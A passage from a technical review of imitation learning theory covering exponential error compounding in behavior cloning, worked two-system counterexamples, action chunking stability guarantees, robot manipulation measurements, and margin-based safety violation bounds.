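$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{cost}}(\hat\pi)\big]\ \ge\ C_2\,\min\Big\{1.05^{H}\,r_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\Big\}.$$

The expectations are over datasets, and the constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend only on $k$ and $s$.

To convert this into demonstrations, suppose the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is below the cap. The learner then needs $C_2\,1.05^H r_n\le\varepsilon$, or

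$$n\ \ge\ \Big(\frac{C_2\,1.05^{H}}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{k/s}.$$

The horizon thus multiplies the number of demonstrations by $1.05^{Hk/s}$. The table gives this factor for two values of $k/s$.

| Horizon $H$ | Factor for $k=s$ | Factor for $k=2s$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 | 131 |
| 100 | 131 | 17,300 |
| 200 | 17,300 | 299 million |

If 1,000 demonstrations were enough for a very short run with $k=s$, a run of 200 steps could therefore need about 17 million.

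The theorem rules out only execution errors below the cap, so it gives no reason to collect more data if an engineer can accept a larger error. With $L=M=2$ the cap equals $C_2/8$, and it shrinks as the policy is allowed to be steeper or to bend more sharply.

In Theorem 2, the cost is zero on every expert run, but with at least some fixed probability the learner's cost reaches a constant times the same minimum, with $1/(ML^2)$ as the cap. A few disastrous runs therefore can't account for the whole error, unlike in Tu and colleagues' doubling example, where only one run in $n$ went wrong.

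### Two systems with the same recordings

The core of the proof is a pair of linear systems with two state variables, $y$ and $z$. Simchowitz and colleagues define them in terms of a parameter $\mu$, unrelated to the $\mu$ in DAgger's guarantee. With $\mu=1/4$, the systems $x_{t+1}=A_ix_t+u_t$ and their experts $u_t=K_ix_t$ are

$$A_1=\begin{bmatrix}1.25&0.375\\-0.375&0.5\end{bmatrix},\qquad K_1=\begin{bmatrix}-1.25&-0.375\\0.375&0\end{bmatrix},$$

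$$A_2=\begin{bmatrix}-0.9375&0.375\\0&0.5\end{bmatrix},\qquad K_2=\begin{bmatrix}0.9375&-0.375\\0&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

Both systems are stable on their own. The eigenvalues of $A_1$ are both 0.875, and those of $A_2$ are $-0.9375$ and 0.5. Without control input, a deviation of 1 in $y$ first rises to about 1.6 in system 1, then falls to 0.03 by step 50. In system 2, it falls to 0.04 by step 50.

Both are also stable under their own experts, and in exactly the same way:

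$$A_1+K_1=A_2+K_2=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&0.5\end{bmatrix}.$$

The expert removes any deviation in $y$ in one step and halves $z$.

Suppose every demonstration starts with $y=0$. In either system, the expert's action is $(-0.375z,\,0)$ and the next state is $(0,\,0.5z)$. The two systems therefore produce identical demonstrations, and no number of them is enough to tell which system they came from. The experts' actions differ when $y$ is nonzero. At the state $(1,0)$, the first expert would play $(-1.25,\,0.375)$ and the second would play $(0.9375,\,0)$. If either expert controlled the other's system, the size of $y$ would grow by a factor of 2.1875 per step.

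A linear learner that copies the recorded actions exactly must have a matrix of the form

$$\hat K=\begin{bmatrix}a&-0.375\\b&0\end{bmatrix},$$

where the data say nothing about $a$ and $b$. With this policy, $z$ no longer affects $y$, and

$$y_{t+1}=(1.25+a)\,y_t\ \text{ in system 1},\qquad y_{t+1}=(-0.9375+a)\,y_t\ \text{ in system 2}.$$

The two multipliers always differ by 2.1875. For both systems to be stable, both multipliers would have to lie between $-1$ and 1, but that interval has a length of only 2. The best compromise is $a=-0.15625$, which makes the multipliers 1.09375 and $-1.09375$. A deviation in $y$ then grows about 88-fold in 50 steps, whichever system the learner faces. (The proof uses the weaker factor 1.0625, and Theorem 1 rounds it down to 1.05.)

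Doing nothing is safe in both systems, but setting $a=b=0$ makes $y$ grow by 25% per step in system 1. Without control, a positive $y$ pushes $z$ down, and the lower $z$ then pulls $y$ back. The expert's recorded action cancels the effect of $z$ on $y$, which is safe for the expert because the expert also cancels the growth of $y$ directly. The learner copies only the first cancellation, which appears in the data, and so removes the effect that kept $y$ from growing.

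A learner could keep some of that mechanism by copying only part of the recorded action. But with $a=b=0$, system 1 becomes unstable once the learner reproduces more than one ninth of the expert's reaction to $z$. A strongly negative $b$ would let the learner copy much more, because $z$ would respond more strongly to $y$ and a weak effect of $z$ on $y$ would then be enough for stability. Such a $b$ requires a steep policy, which is why the cap in Theorem 1 depends on $L$. The cap also depends on $M$, because a policy that can bend sharply can match the expert at most recorded states and still have a different slope at the origin.

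### Where the first error comes from

The linear pair alone does not give a lower bound. The recordings are noiseless, so one demonstration with $z\ne0$ determines the expert's reaction to $z$ exactly. A learner that starts with $y=0$ then stays there, so it has no error to amplify. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore add a subproblem that the learner can never solve exactly.

They introduce $k$ more state variables, written $w$ here, and a second region of the state space centered three units from the origin. Half of all runs start there. The expert's first action in this region is $g(w)$ in the $y$ direction, where $g$ is an unknown smooth function, and the dynamics subtract the same $g(w)$. The expert therefore lands exactly on the origin and stays there. The learner has only an estimate $\hat g$, so it lands at about

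$$y=\hat g(w)-g(w).$$

A finite number of samples cannot determine a general smooth function, so this error is typically of order $r_n$. It points in the $y$ direction, the one direction in which the learner has not learned how to react. With $k=s$ and 1,000 demonstrations, and ignoring constants, the learner starts about 0.001 from the origin. At the best compromise rate, the deviation is about 0.09 after 50 more steps and would reach 1 after 77 if the system were still linear there.

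The other half of the runs start close to the origin with $y=0$ and make the learner copy the expert's reaction to $z$. Since the policy's second derivatives are at most $M$, matching the expert throughout a small enough ball also makes the slope at the origin nearly right. Smooth functions that equal 1 inside a ball and 0 outside a larger one join the two regions without a jump. A small scale factor on $g$ keeps the nonlinear terms too weak to destabilize the whole system.

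The learner might still try to offset its landing error with a constant push. To rule this out, the construction includes an unknown sign that determines whether the error lands slightly closer to the origin or slightly farther away. The distance between the trajectories for the two signs grows exponentially, so they cannot both stay near the origin. State-independent noise does not change this, because the proof can use the same random draws for both trajectories, and these cancel in the difference.

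With a nonlinear policy, the multiplier changes as the state moves, but Simchowitz and colleagues show that the exponential growth continues until the state is far enough from the origin for the curvature to matter. They do this with an argument that Jin and colleagues (2017) used to show how fast gradient descent leaves a saddle point.

### Policies that escape the bound

The result depends on each of its premises. If the learner knew which of the two systems it faced, it could choose $a=-1.25$ or $a=0.9375$ and remove any deviation in $y$ at once. A single demonstration near the origin with a nonzero $y$ would also be enough, because the expert's action there would reveal the system. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove a positive result, Theorem 5, for data that are spread out enough.

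Relaxing the restriction to simple policies has less obvious effects, which are easiest to see with one state variable. Let

$$y_{t+1}=\xi\,m\,y_t+u_t ,$$

where the learner knows $m>1$ but not the sign $\xi$, which is 1 or $-1$. This equation represents only the unstable direction of the problem, so unlike the full systems it is unstable without control. Near zero, a smooth deterministic policy is approximately $u=ay$ plus a constant. Deviations then grow by a factor of $m+a$ or $-m+a$ per step, and the larger of these is at least $m$ in size.

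A policy with memory can determine the sign. It does nothing at the first step, observes $y_2$, and computes $y_2/y_1=\xi m$. From then on it applies $-(y_2/y_1)\,y_t$, which takes the state to zero. This works even if $m$ is unknown. If $m$ is known, the policy needs only a clock, not memory. It can apply $-my$ at odd steps and $my$ at even steps, and one of the two sends the state to zero.

Randomness helps if the size of the random actions depends on the state. Suppose the policy plays $my$ or $-my$ with equal probability. At each step the state goes to zero with probability 1/2, and otherwise its size grows by a factor of $2m$. After $t$ steps it is still nonzero with probability only $2^{-t}$. The average deviation still grows as $m^t$ because the few runs that remain nonzero are so far from zero. But if the cost per step is at most 1, those runs add little to the average cost. Simchowitz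 and colleagues compare this to a gambler who doubles the stake until ruined, where ruin corresponds to the state reaching zero, which is the goal here.

The third escape is a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state but is not smooth. It divides the line into rings around zero, each extending $(2m)^2$ times as far as the one inside it, and its action alternates between $my$ and $-my$ from one ring to the next. A wrong action multiplies the deviation by $2m$, so after at most two wrong actions the state is in the next ring, where the action is correct. The rings become arbitrarily narrow toward zero, and the policy's slope changes sign from each ring to the next.

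The table compares these policies for $m=1.1$ and an initial deviation of 0.01.

| Policy | Property it gives up | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Best smooth deterministic policy | none | 1.17 after 50 steps and growing |
| Infers the sign from the first step | reads only the current state | at most 0.011, zero from step 3 |
| Alternates by the clock | reads only the current state | at most 0.022, zero from step 3 |
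| Chooses at random | noise independent of the state | average at most 0.017, counting at most 1 per run |
| Alternates by ring | smoothness | at most 0.048, zero from step 4 |

The same ideas work on the full construction behind Theorem 1. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the execution error can stay at order $r_n$ for any horizon with non-smooth policies, policies that repeat a pattern every three steps, or policies that play three actions at a time without observing the state in between. The lower bound therefore does not extend to richer policies on this construction. But they build these policies from the matrices of the two candidate systems, so the proof doesn't show that a network trained on the recordings would find one.

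Other work also supports the role of memory. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that supervised error can compound as $2^H$, and that it compounds less when the policy predicts the expert's action from an earlier state instead of the current one. Such a policy still computes a new action at every step.

### Random policies in general

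Theorem 3 covers a much larger class of random policies. The average action must still be smooth, but the noise may now depend on the state. The class includes Gaussian policies whose spread varies from state to state, and mixtures of several simple policies, provided no component is too unlikely. Very rare, very large actions also cannot account for most of the randomness. Without this restriction, a policy that is non-smooth almost all the time could add a rare, huge action that makes its average look smooth.

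For this class, and for large enough $n$, the lower bound on the execution error is of order

$$\min\big\{1.05^{H}\,r_n,\ r_n^{\,1-\kappa}\big\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how rare the large actions can be. The error here is the root-mean-square cost, which gives more weight to rare bad runs than the average does. Simchowitz and colleagues suspect that a sharper analysis would give the same result for the average.

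The exponential term now matters only until it reaches $r_n^{1-\kappa}$. If we set $\kappa=0.1$ and $k=s$ and ignore constants, then for long runs the learner needs at least about 2,150 demonstrations to bring the error down to 0.001, compared with 1,000 to bring the on-expert error down to the same level. This rate is worse but no longer depends on $H$. The random choice between $my$ and $-my$ belongs to this class and has an error of the same form, so on this construction the theorem can be improved only in the value of $\kappa$.

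### When the system is unstable without the expert

All the escapes above depend on the learner having only a few possibilities to try. Theorem 4 removes this advantage by allowing dynamics that are unstable without the expert. The bound becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{cost}}(\hat\pi)\big]\ \ge\ C_2\min\{2^{H}r_n,\,1\},$$

and it applies to every non-interactive algorithm, including those whose policies are non-smooth, random or dependent on the whole history. For $k=s$ and a horizon of 20, the factor is already about a million.

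In this construction the expert cancels the dynamics completely at every step, so its recordings never show what happens to a deviation. When the learner makes its first error, the dynamics rotate the resulting deviation in an unknown way and lengthen it. An action can shorten the deviation only if it points roughly in the opposite direction. With many state variables, a random direction is almost certainly close to perpendicular to any direction the learner chooses, so by Pythagoras' theorem the action makes the deviation longer. Remembering earlier steps does not help the learner, because each step takes place in a different region of the state space, with its own rotation.

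The theorem holds only for $2\le H\le\frac12e^{d/8}$, where $d$ is the number of state variables, so long horizons require many dimensions. A horizon of 100 requires at least 43 state variables, and a horizon of 1,000 requires 61. A seven-joint robot arm described by its joint angles and speeds has 14, so the theorem covers a horizon of only two steps. Simchowitz and colleagues think some such condition is necessary, since with few dimensions a version of the ring policy could probably try enough directions to recover. Theorem 4 is the stronger result about policies, but this condition means its $2^H$ bound applies to fewer physical systems than one might expect.

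### Simulations of the hard system

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on the construction behind Theorem 1, using four state variables and a small random network as $g$. They set $\mu=1/8$ instead of 1/4, which makes the instability milder. They trained each policy on 8,192 demonstrations and ran it for up to 32 steps from 16 starting states, with five training seeds. They scored each run by its largest deviation in $y$, which is zero for the expert.

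Ordinary behavior cloning with a squared loss did badly and got worse during training. Its validation loss on expert data fell while the cost of its own runs rose, so an engineer who chose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss would tend to choose a bad controller. The two matrices suggest why performance worsened. A policy that does almost nothing is stable, but as training brings its reaction to $z$ closer to the expert's, it loses the coupling that held $y$ back. The one-ninth threshold is the same for every $\mu$.

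Random actions, drawn from a normal distribution without regard to the state, caused larger errors than the learned policies at first. But these errors did not accumulate, because the system is stable on its own, and random actions eventually outperformed all the learned policies. Taking no action had the same advantage. Random actions are not a useful controller, since they do not imitate anything, but the comparison shows that the learned feedback itself caused the learned policies' errors to grow.

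Diffusion policies and a method that adds noise to the training data both did better than ordinary behavior cloning. Diffusion policies that executed several actions at a time did better still, without exponential growth. All of these differ from simple policies in some way, which fits the theory.

The simulations are a weak test of the growth rate, though. With $\mu=1/8$, the best compromise policy multiplies deviations by only 1.047 per step, or 4.3 over 32 steps. The runs also used only system 1, where a learner that does not react to $y$ multiplies deviations by 1.125 per step, or 43 in total. They show how common training methods behave on one member of the family, whereas the theorem is about the worst member for each method.

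### From the worst case to ordinary tasks

The argument works only if the two systems are very different, and their multipliers for $y$ differ by more than 2. Without control, $y$ changes sign at every step in system 2 but not in system 1. An engineer with even a rough model of the machine could tell which behavior to expect. If a controller runs many times per second, the state of a physical machine changes little between steps, so multipliers near $-1$ would be unusual. This pair is therefore a poor model of a robot arm, although harder pairs may exist among realistic systems.

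The hard family needs every expert run near the origin to have $y$ exactly zero, and data this narrow are also unusual. A human demonstrator wobbles and corrects, and each correction contains some information about how to react to a deviation. But recordings from a well-tuned automatic controller can come close to $y = 0$, and a correction that appears only a few times in the data may have little influence on a network's fit.

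Measurements on robot tasks suggest that errors also grow outside constructed examples. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* tracked small action errors from individual states in simulated manipulation tasks. Among the states where the growth rate could be determined, errors often grew. The growth was fast over short windows, but the deviation leveled off over longer ones. A constant growth factor, such as $1.05$ per step over a whole run, therefore describes these tasks poorly, even if the early growth is real.

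There is also evidence that ordinary growth in error with the horizon has another cause. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studies learners that see only part of the state while imitating an expert that sees all of it, and so often cannot represent the expert's policy. In earlier experiments on similar tasks, the learner could represent the expert and the horizon made little difference. The paper concludes from this contrast that the mismatch may matter more for horizon dependence than a shortage of demonstrations. A mismatch is not necessary for exponential growth, since the learner in Simchowitz and colleagues' construction can represent the expert perfectly and still fails. But if mismatch is the main cause in practice, collecting more demonstrations will not remove the error at any horizon.

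The theorem agrees better with practice on the source of the instability. Simchowitz and colleagues connect it to experiments by Block and colleagues (2023), who found that behavior cloning struggles mainly because of feedback between the dynamics and an imperfect policy, even when the dynamics are stable. In those experiments, the choice of optimizer alone could change how well a policy performed when executed.

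## Playing actions without feedback: action chunking

The lower bound in the previous section covers policies that choose each action from the current state alone. Most current robot policies instead read the state once and play several actions before reading it again, which roboticists call action chunking. Zhang and colleagues prove that action chunking can prevent exponential error growth if the dynamics are stable on their own, using the same demonstrations as ordinary behavior cloning. This holds even though control engineers usually advise against running a machine without feedback, because nothing corrects small errors in the meantime.

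### Two lengths

A chunking policy has a predicted length $p$ and an executed length $\ell\le p$.

1. In training, a network learns to map the state at one step of a demonstration to the expert's next $p$ actions.
2. When the learner drives, the network reads the state and predicts $p$ actions.
3. The robot plays the first $\ell$ of them without reading the state.
4. The network reads the new state, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.

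With $\ell=1$, the robot executes only the first action of each prediction, then makes a new prediction. Each action again depends only on the current state, so the lower bound applies however large $p$ is. The theory therefore concerns the executed length $\ell$, and Zhang and colleagues set $p=\ell$ to simplify the notation.

They describe a chunk as the result of an imagined run. The learner has a policy $\hat\pi$ and an implied model $\hat g$ of the dynamics. Starting from the real state $z_0=x$, it computes

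$$z_{s+1}=\hat g\big(z_s,\hat\pi(z_s)\big),\qquad s=0,1,\dots,\ell-1,$$

and the chunk consists of the actions $\hat\pi(z_0),\dots,\hat\pi(z_{\ell-1})$. A real network need not contain such a model explicitly. The description only restricts which action sequences it may produce.

### A chunk on the sloping road

On the road that slopes toward the center of the lane, the car follows $x_{t+1}=0.9\,x_t+u_t$, and the learner steers by $0.2x$. With feedback at every step, this learner multiplies deviations by 1.1. Suppose its implied model is $\hat g(x,u)=0.3x+u$, which greatly exaggerates the slope. In the imagined run, each deviation halves at every step, so the predicted actions from state $x$ are $0.2x$, $0.1x$, $0.05x$ and so on. The first action still pushes the car outward, but the later ones are weak enough for the real slope to bring it back.

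| Executed length $\ell$ | One chunk multiplies a deviation by | A deviation of 1 cm after 48 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 97 cm |
| 2 | 1.09 | 7.9 cm |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.6 cm |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.56 cm |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.07 cm |

The policy and the model are equally wrong in every row, but the rows differ in how often the learner's harmful reaction to a deviation restarts at full strength.

This works only if the imagined run is stable. If the learner had the correct model, $\hat g(x,u)=0.9x+u$, it would predict the actions $0.2x$, $0.22x$, $0.242x$ and so on. It would have chosen the same actions with feedback, so the deviation would grow by 10% per step at any chunk length.

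### The general argument

Zhang and colleagues make three assumptions for their result. The real dynamics are exponentially incrementally stable without feedback, with constants $C$ and $\rho$. The learner's policy, acting on its own implied model, is stable with the same constants. The policy is also $L$-Lipschitz. The result does not require the implied model to resemble the real dynamics or the policy to resemble the expert's.

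Consider two runs of the chunking learner whose states differ by $d$ when a chunk begins. The imagined runs converge, so after $s$ steps the imagined states differ by at most $C\rho^sd$ and the predicted actions by at most $LC\rho^sd$. The robot then plays these actions on the real dynamics. By the end of the chunk, the initial gap has faded to at most $C\rho^\ell d$. The action difference at step $s$ has had $\ell-1-s$ steps to fade, so it contributes at most

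$$C\rho^{\,\ell-1-s}\cdot LC\rho^{s}d=LC^2\rho^{\,\ell-1}d .$$

There are $\ell$ such contributions. The gap at the end of the chunk is therefore at most

$$\big(C\rho^{\ell}+LC^2\,\ell\rho^{\,\ell-1}\big)\,d\ \le\ (1+L)\,C^2\,\ell\rho^{\,\ell-1}\,d .$$

Since $\rho^\ell$ shrinks faster than $\ell$ grows, this factor is below 1 for long enough chunks. The policy reads the state only at the end of a chunk, when the gap is already smaller than $d$. Its reaction can widen the gap early in the next chunk, but the gap shrinks again by the end of that chunk.

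To guarantee shrinkage at an average rate of $\sqrt\rho$ per step, the chunk must satisfy

$$(1+L)\,C^2\,\ell\rho^{\,\ell-1}\le\rho^{\,\ell/2},$$

which holds once

$$\ell\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\log\big(\text{a polynomial in }L\text{ and }C\big)}{\log(1/\rho)} .$$

The next table solves the exact conditions for $L=1$.

| $\rho$ | $C$ | Executed length that guarantees any shrinkage | Length that guarantees the rate $\sqrt\rho$ |
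|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 60 | 135 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 109 | 233 |

A tenfold increase in $C$ at most roughly doubles the required chunk length, because $C$ enters through a logarithm. Slow convergence increases the length more. Zhang and colleagues describe the required chunks as short, which is reasonable for $\rho=0.5$ but hardly for $\rho=0.9$. The condition is also conservative. For the car on the sloping road ($C=1$, $\rho=0.9$, $L=0.2$), it guarantees shrinkage only for chunks of at least 38 actions, while the actual threshold is 4.

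### From stability to execution error

Once the chunking learner's loop is stable, one can treat the expert's run as a disturbed run of that loop, as in Tu and colleagues' proof. The disturbance is now the difference between the expert's action and the corresponding action in the chunk the learner would have predicted from the expert's state. Behavior cloning on chunks minimizes exactly these differences. Theorem 1 concludes that

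$$\text{execution error}\ \le\ K(L,C,\rho)\cdot\text{on-expert error},$$

where both errors are summed squares over the run and $K$ does not depend on $H$. If the on-expert error falls as $n^{-\alpha}$, so does the execution error. The exponential factor in the number of demonstrations is gone.

The constant can still be large. For $L=1$, $C=2$ and chunks that guarantee the rate $\sqrt\rho$, the proof bounds the summed distance between the trajectories by around 100 times the summed action error if $\rho=0.5$, and by over 2,000 times if $\rho=0.9$. For squared errors, these factors are also squared.

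The learner must predict $\ell$ actions from one state, which is a harder regression problem. Zhang and colleagues expect this to require negligibly more data because the chunks are short, but they don't prove it. Their guarantee also requires the implied loop to be stable. The expert paired with the true dynamics meets this condition, so the class contains a policy with zero error, but ordinary training does not enforce stability. They suggest adding a stability penalty or relying on the network's architecture to favor stable sequences.

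### Chunk length in experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the distinction between predicted and executed length on robomimic, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. They chose its tool-hanging task, which requires a precise insertion. To rule out quirks of human behavior, they trained a deterministic expert with access to the full state and recorded 100 of its trajectories. They then trained networks that differed only in how many actions they predicted, and ran each one with several executed lengths.

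Success rose sharply when a network executed slightly more than one action before taking a new observation. The number of actions it predicted mattered less, and the effect of that number was temporary. The comparison across executed lengths uses the same trained network, so the gain cannot come from better features learned on a harder training task.

Chunking also reduced the exponential error growth in a synthetic test on the hard example from Simchowitz and colleagues' work. This result confirms the mechanism on a system built to show the problem.

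The prediction also implies that chunking should do poorly on systems that are unstable without feedback. Robomimic has the kind of low-level tracking controller that, according to Zhang and colleagues, makes the dynamics stable for the policy. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has no such controller and is unstable without feedback, and chunking failed badly on it.

### Measuring whether robots absorb an error

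The argument that a tracking controller makes manipulation stable is plausible but leaves out contact with objects. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, a preprint by Aryan Goyal, tests the premise directly on twelve simulated manipulation tasks, four from each of three benchmarks.

At a state from a demonstration, Goyal replays the recorded actions twice. In the second replay, random noise shifts the first action, with a size equal to a trained policy's typical action error (for two tasks without a policy of their own, a value borrowed from another). All later actions stay the same. If $y_j$ and $y'_j$ are the measured states after $j$ steps of the two replays, the propagation rate $\lambda$ is the slope in

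$$\log\|y_j-y'_j\|\ \approx\ \alpha+\lambda j .$$

A positive $\lambda$ means the error grows. The procedure averages the slope over eight noisy replays and usually fits it over 24 steps. It labels a state stable or unstable only if the rate is large enough to matter and clearly different from zero given the spread among the replays. All other states are unresolved.

The twelve tasks supply about 559,000 demonstration states, 60% of them from a single coffee-making task. The ranges below are over tasks.

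| Smallest rate that counts | Stable | Unresolved | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.043 per step (main setting) | 0–5.5% | 67–96% | 3–31% |
| about 0.025 per step | 0.2–11.5% | 49–76% | 21–47% |

The thresholds in the table are inferred from the published counts. The preprint's stated rule is that an error must double or halve over the window, which is a rate of 0.029 per step over 24 steps. In the lifting task, a quarter of the states had rates above 0.035, so at least that many should have passed, but only 22% did. A threshold of 0.043 fits the counts and also appears in one of the preprint's figures. Under the stated rule, the shares would lie between those in the two rows. Stable states are rare in both rows, so the main finding holds, but the size of the unresolved class depends on the threshold.

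The problem matters more for the results over eight steps, where the unstable share rises to between 40% and 85%. Over eight steps, a rate of 0.043 produces growth of only 41%, not a doubling. Part of the rise is real, because errors grow fastest right after the disturbance, but the unchanged threshold makes it look larger than it is.

Most unresolved states are unresolved because their rates are small. In the robomimic lifting task, for example, 97% of the states that passed the size test also had a clear sign. The median rate was positive in every task, ranging from 0.007 for making coffee to 0.026 for hanging a tool. Over 24 steps, these rates correspond to growth by factors of about 1.2 and 1.9. So in a typical state, an error persisted or grew slowly and seldom faded.

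### What the measurements count against

These results are evidence against describing manipulation with a single contraction rate. Exponential incremental stability allows early growth, because of the factor $C$, but it also requires eventual shrinkage, which Goyal rarely finds within 24 steps. Even a state that only just qualifies as stable, with $\lambda=-0.043$, has $\rho\approx0.96$. With $L=1$ and $C=2$, the general argument would then require 168 actions to guarantee any shrinkage, while most of the policies in the study predict eight.

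The theorem is unaffected because it assumes that the dynamics are stable. The probe disturbs only one action, and only the part that changes the hand's position, so it doesn't measure how errors from successive chunks add up.

The measurements also do not rule out that chunking slows error growth when the dynamics merely preserve a deviation. An example is the earlier car on a level road, $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t$, with the learner that steers by $0.1x$. With feedback at every step, a deviation grows 117-fold in 50 steps. If the learner's implied model halves deviations at each step, a chunk of ten actions multiplies a deviation by 1.2, and five chunks multiply it by 2.5. The growth is still exponential in the horizon, but it is small over 50 steps.

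More frequent feedback would not have helped much in these tasks either, since the policies rarely corrected a disturbance even when they chose a new action at every step. Where the error clearly grew during blind execution, feedback often made it unclear whether the error grew or shrank, which is some improvement. But there were almost no states where the error grew during blind execution and clearly shrank with feedback.

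Rates also varied widely within a task, so no single chunk length is likely to suit a whole run. Goyal trained a classifier on camera images and the robot's joint readings to tell unstable states from stable ones. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly 63% to 94% of the time, depending on the task, though some of these figures rest on very few stable states. A robot might use such a classifier to decide when to look again.

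### Looking at an older state

The calculation for the level road has a general counterpart in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, by Lazzati and colleagues. They assume deterministic dynamics in which a gap between two states never grows by itself, and in which a difference in actions adds at most its own size. Suppose the learner starts a chunk of $k$ actions at a distance $d$ from the expert. Each action can then be wrong by about $d$, plus the supervised error $\epsilon$. After $k$ steps the distance is at most about $(k+1)d+k\epsilon$. Repeating this over $H/k$ chunks gives an execution error of order

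$$(k+1)^{H/k}\,\epsilon .$$

For $H=100$, the factor is about $10^{30}$ with single actions, $2.6\times10^{10}$ with chunks of 10, and 2,600 with chunks of 50. The bound is tight in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues get a better result because, under their assumptions, action errors fade within a chunk and the dynamics remove what remains.

Lazzati and colleagues prove the same bound for a delayed policy, which bases each action on the state $k$ steps earlier. That earlier state is closer to the expert's path because less error had built up by then. Chunking is therefore not the only way to get this benefit, and the benefit does not come from making fewer decisions.

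### Pauses, delays and ensembles

A rival explanation for why action chunking helps is that people often don't choose each action from the current state alone, as a Markovian demonstrator would. In one task, a person guides a robot hand to a drawer handle, waits for several steps, and then pulls. The scene barely changes during the wait, so a policy whose only input is the current image cannot determine how long it has been waiting. Action chunking can avoid this problem when a chunk begins before the wait and includes all of it.

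Lazzati and colleagues looked for this effect in Libero, a benchmark with 50 human demonstrations per task. Across 90 tasks, the image from ten steps earlier predicted the demonstrator's action better than the current image did, which suggests that the demonstrators were not Markovian. But the size of this effect on each task had little relation to how much chunking improved success, so this effect explains only part of the benefit.

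They then compared success rates, in percent, using the best chunk length and the best delay for each set of tasks. The last column is for a policy that picks a new random delay at every step.

| Tasks | New action from current image | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero, 90 tasks | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero, 10 tasks | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic, can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
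| Robomimic, square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic, transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic, tool hanging | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero, a fixed delay does about as well as chunking or better. On tool hanging, it recovers only half of chunking's gain, and random delays recover most of the rest. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the difference to implicit ensembling. A chunking network learns to predict the same action from the current image, from the previous one, and so on. Using several of these predictions resembles averaging several models, which usually reduces error. They report that random delays also match chunking on real robots, and that an explicit ensemble of delayed policies often outperforms chunking.

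These results are strong evidence that a robot doesn't have to commit to a sequence of actions to get the benefit of chunking. They are weaker evidence that stability isn't the reason for the benefit, because a delay also weakens the link between a new deviation and the next action. On the sloping road, the same learner with a delay of two steps follows $x_{t+1}=0.9\,x_t+0.05\,x_{t-2}$, and its deviations die out. Zhang and colleagues' theorem covers only chunks, but the mechanism behind it could operate in both chunked and delayed policies.

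The tool-hanging experiment by Zhang and colleagues rules out some of the rival explanations for the gain from longer executed chunks. Their expert was deterministic and Markovian and the learner saw the full state, so neither pauses nor missing information can explain the gain. For the same reason, it can't be explained by the proposal from Zeng and colleagues (2026), which Goyal summarizes, that chunking makes up for a policy's short memory. Implicit ensembling could still explain the gain, because a network that executes more of each chunk also uses more of the relationships it has learned.

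## From small trajectory error to a bound on safety violations

A bound on execution error limits how far the learner strays from the expert, whether the bound comes from a stability constraint or from action chunking. It does not by itself limit how often the car enters the oncoming lane. Let $F$ be a forbidden set of states. A run of $H$ steps is safe if none of its states lies in $F$. With the starting state drawn from $D$, the violation probability is

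$$p_F=\Pr\big[\hat x_t\in F\ \text{for some}\ t\le H\big].$$

A guarantee can take three forms, which differ in the failures they still allow.

| Guarantee | Formal statement | Failures it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | $\mathbb{E}[G]\le\varepsilon$ | rare runs that end very far from the expert |
| Violation probability | $p_F\le\eta$ | a share $\eta$ of all runs |
| Every start | $\hat x_t\notin F$ for all $t\le H$ and all $\hat x_1\in S$ | only runs that start outside $S$ |

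The stability results bound the average error, whereas *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) defines a guarantee for a whole set $S$, under which the system is certain to reach a goal state eventually while the policy keeps it inside $S$. Without further assumptions, no number of random runs can establish a guarantee for every start, because a single bad start may have probability zero of being sampled. Such a guarantee requires a proof about the whole set, for example one that uses a barrier function.

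### Stable but unsafe, and safe but unstable

A stable learner can still be unsafe, because stability limits the distance between its runs without restricting where they go. Suppose the oncoming lane begins 0.9 meters from the center of the car's own lane. A learner that steers by $-0.5x+0.5$ halves the gap between any two of its runs at every step, so it is as stable as the expert. But the car settles 1 meter from the center, and if it starts in the center, it enters the oncoming lane at the fourth step.

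A system that settles at a safe point can still enter a forbidden region on the way there. In the first of Simchowitz and colleagues' two linear systems, a deviation of 1 rises to about 1.6 before it fades, so the system would enter a forbidden region that begins at 1.5.

With $k=0.1$ and a bias of 0.01, the unstable learner is 0.57 meters off center after 20 steps and 0.88 meters after 24, and it crosses the line at step 25. Every 20-step run that starts from the center is safe, so a test of that length would not reveal the instability.

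### The margin argument

Small trajectory error implies safety if the expert stays far enough from the forbidden set $F$. Suppose every state on every expert run is at least $r$ away from $F$. If the learner enters $F$ at step $t$, its state is at least $r$ from the expert's state at that step, so the summed gap $G$ for that run is at least $r$.

Markov's inequality turns this into a probability. If $G\ge r$ on a share $p$ of runs, those runs alone contribute at least $pr$ to the average, so $p\le\mathbb{E}[G]/r$. Hence

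$$p_F\ \le\ \Pr[G\ge r]\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb{E}[G]}{r}.$$

For a contracting closed loop, Tu and colleagues' constrained learner has an average gap of order $\sqrt{q/n}$, where $q$ is the number of policy parameters. Take 8 as an illustrative value for the constants. To keep the violation probability below $\eta$, it is then enough that

$$\frac{8\sqrt{q/n}}{r}\le\eta,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ \ge\ q\Big(\frac{8}{r\eta}\Big)^2 .$$

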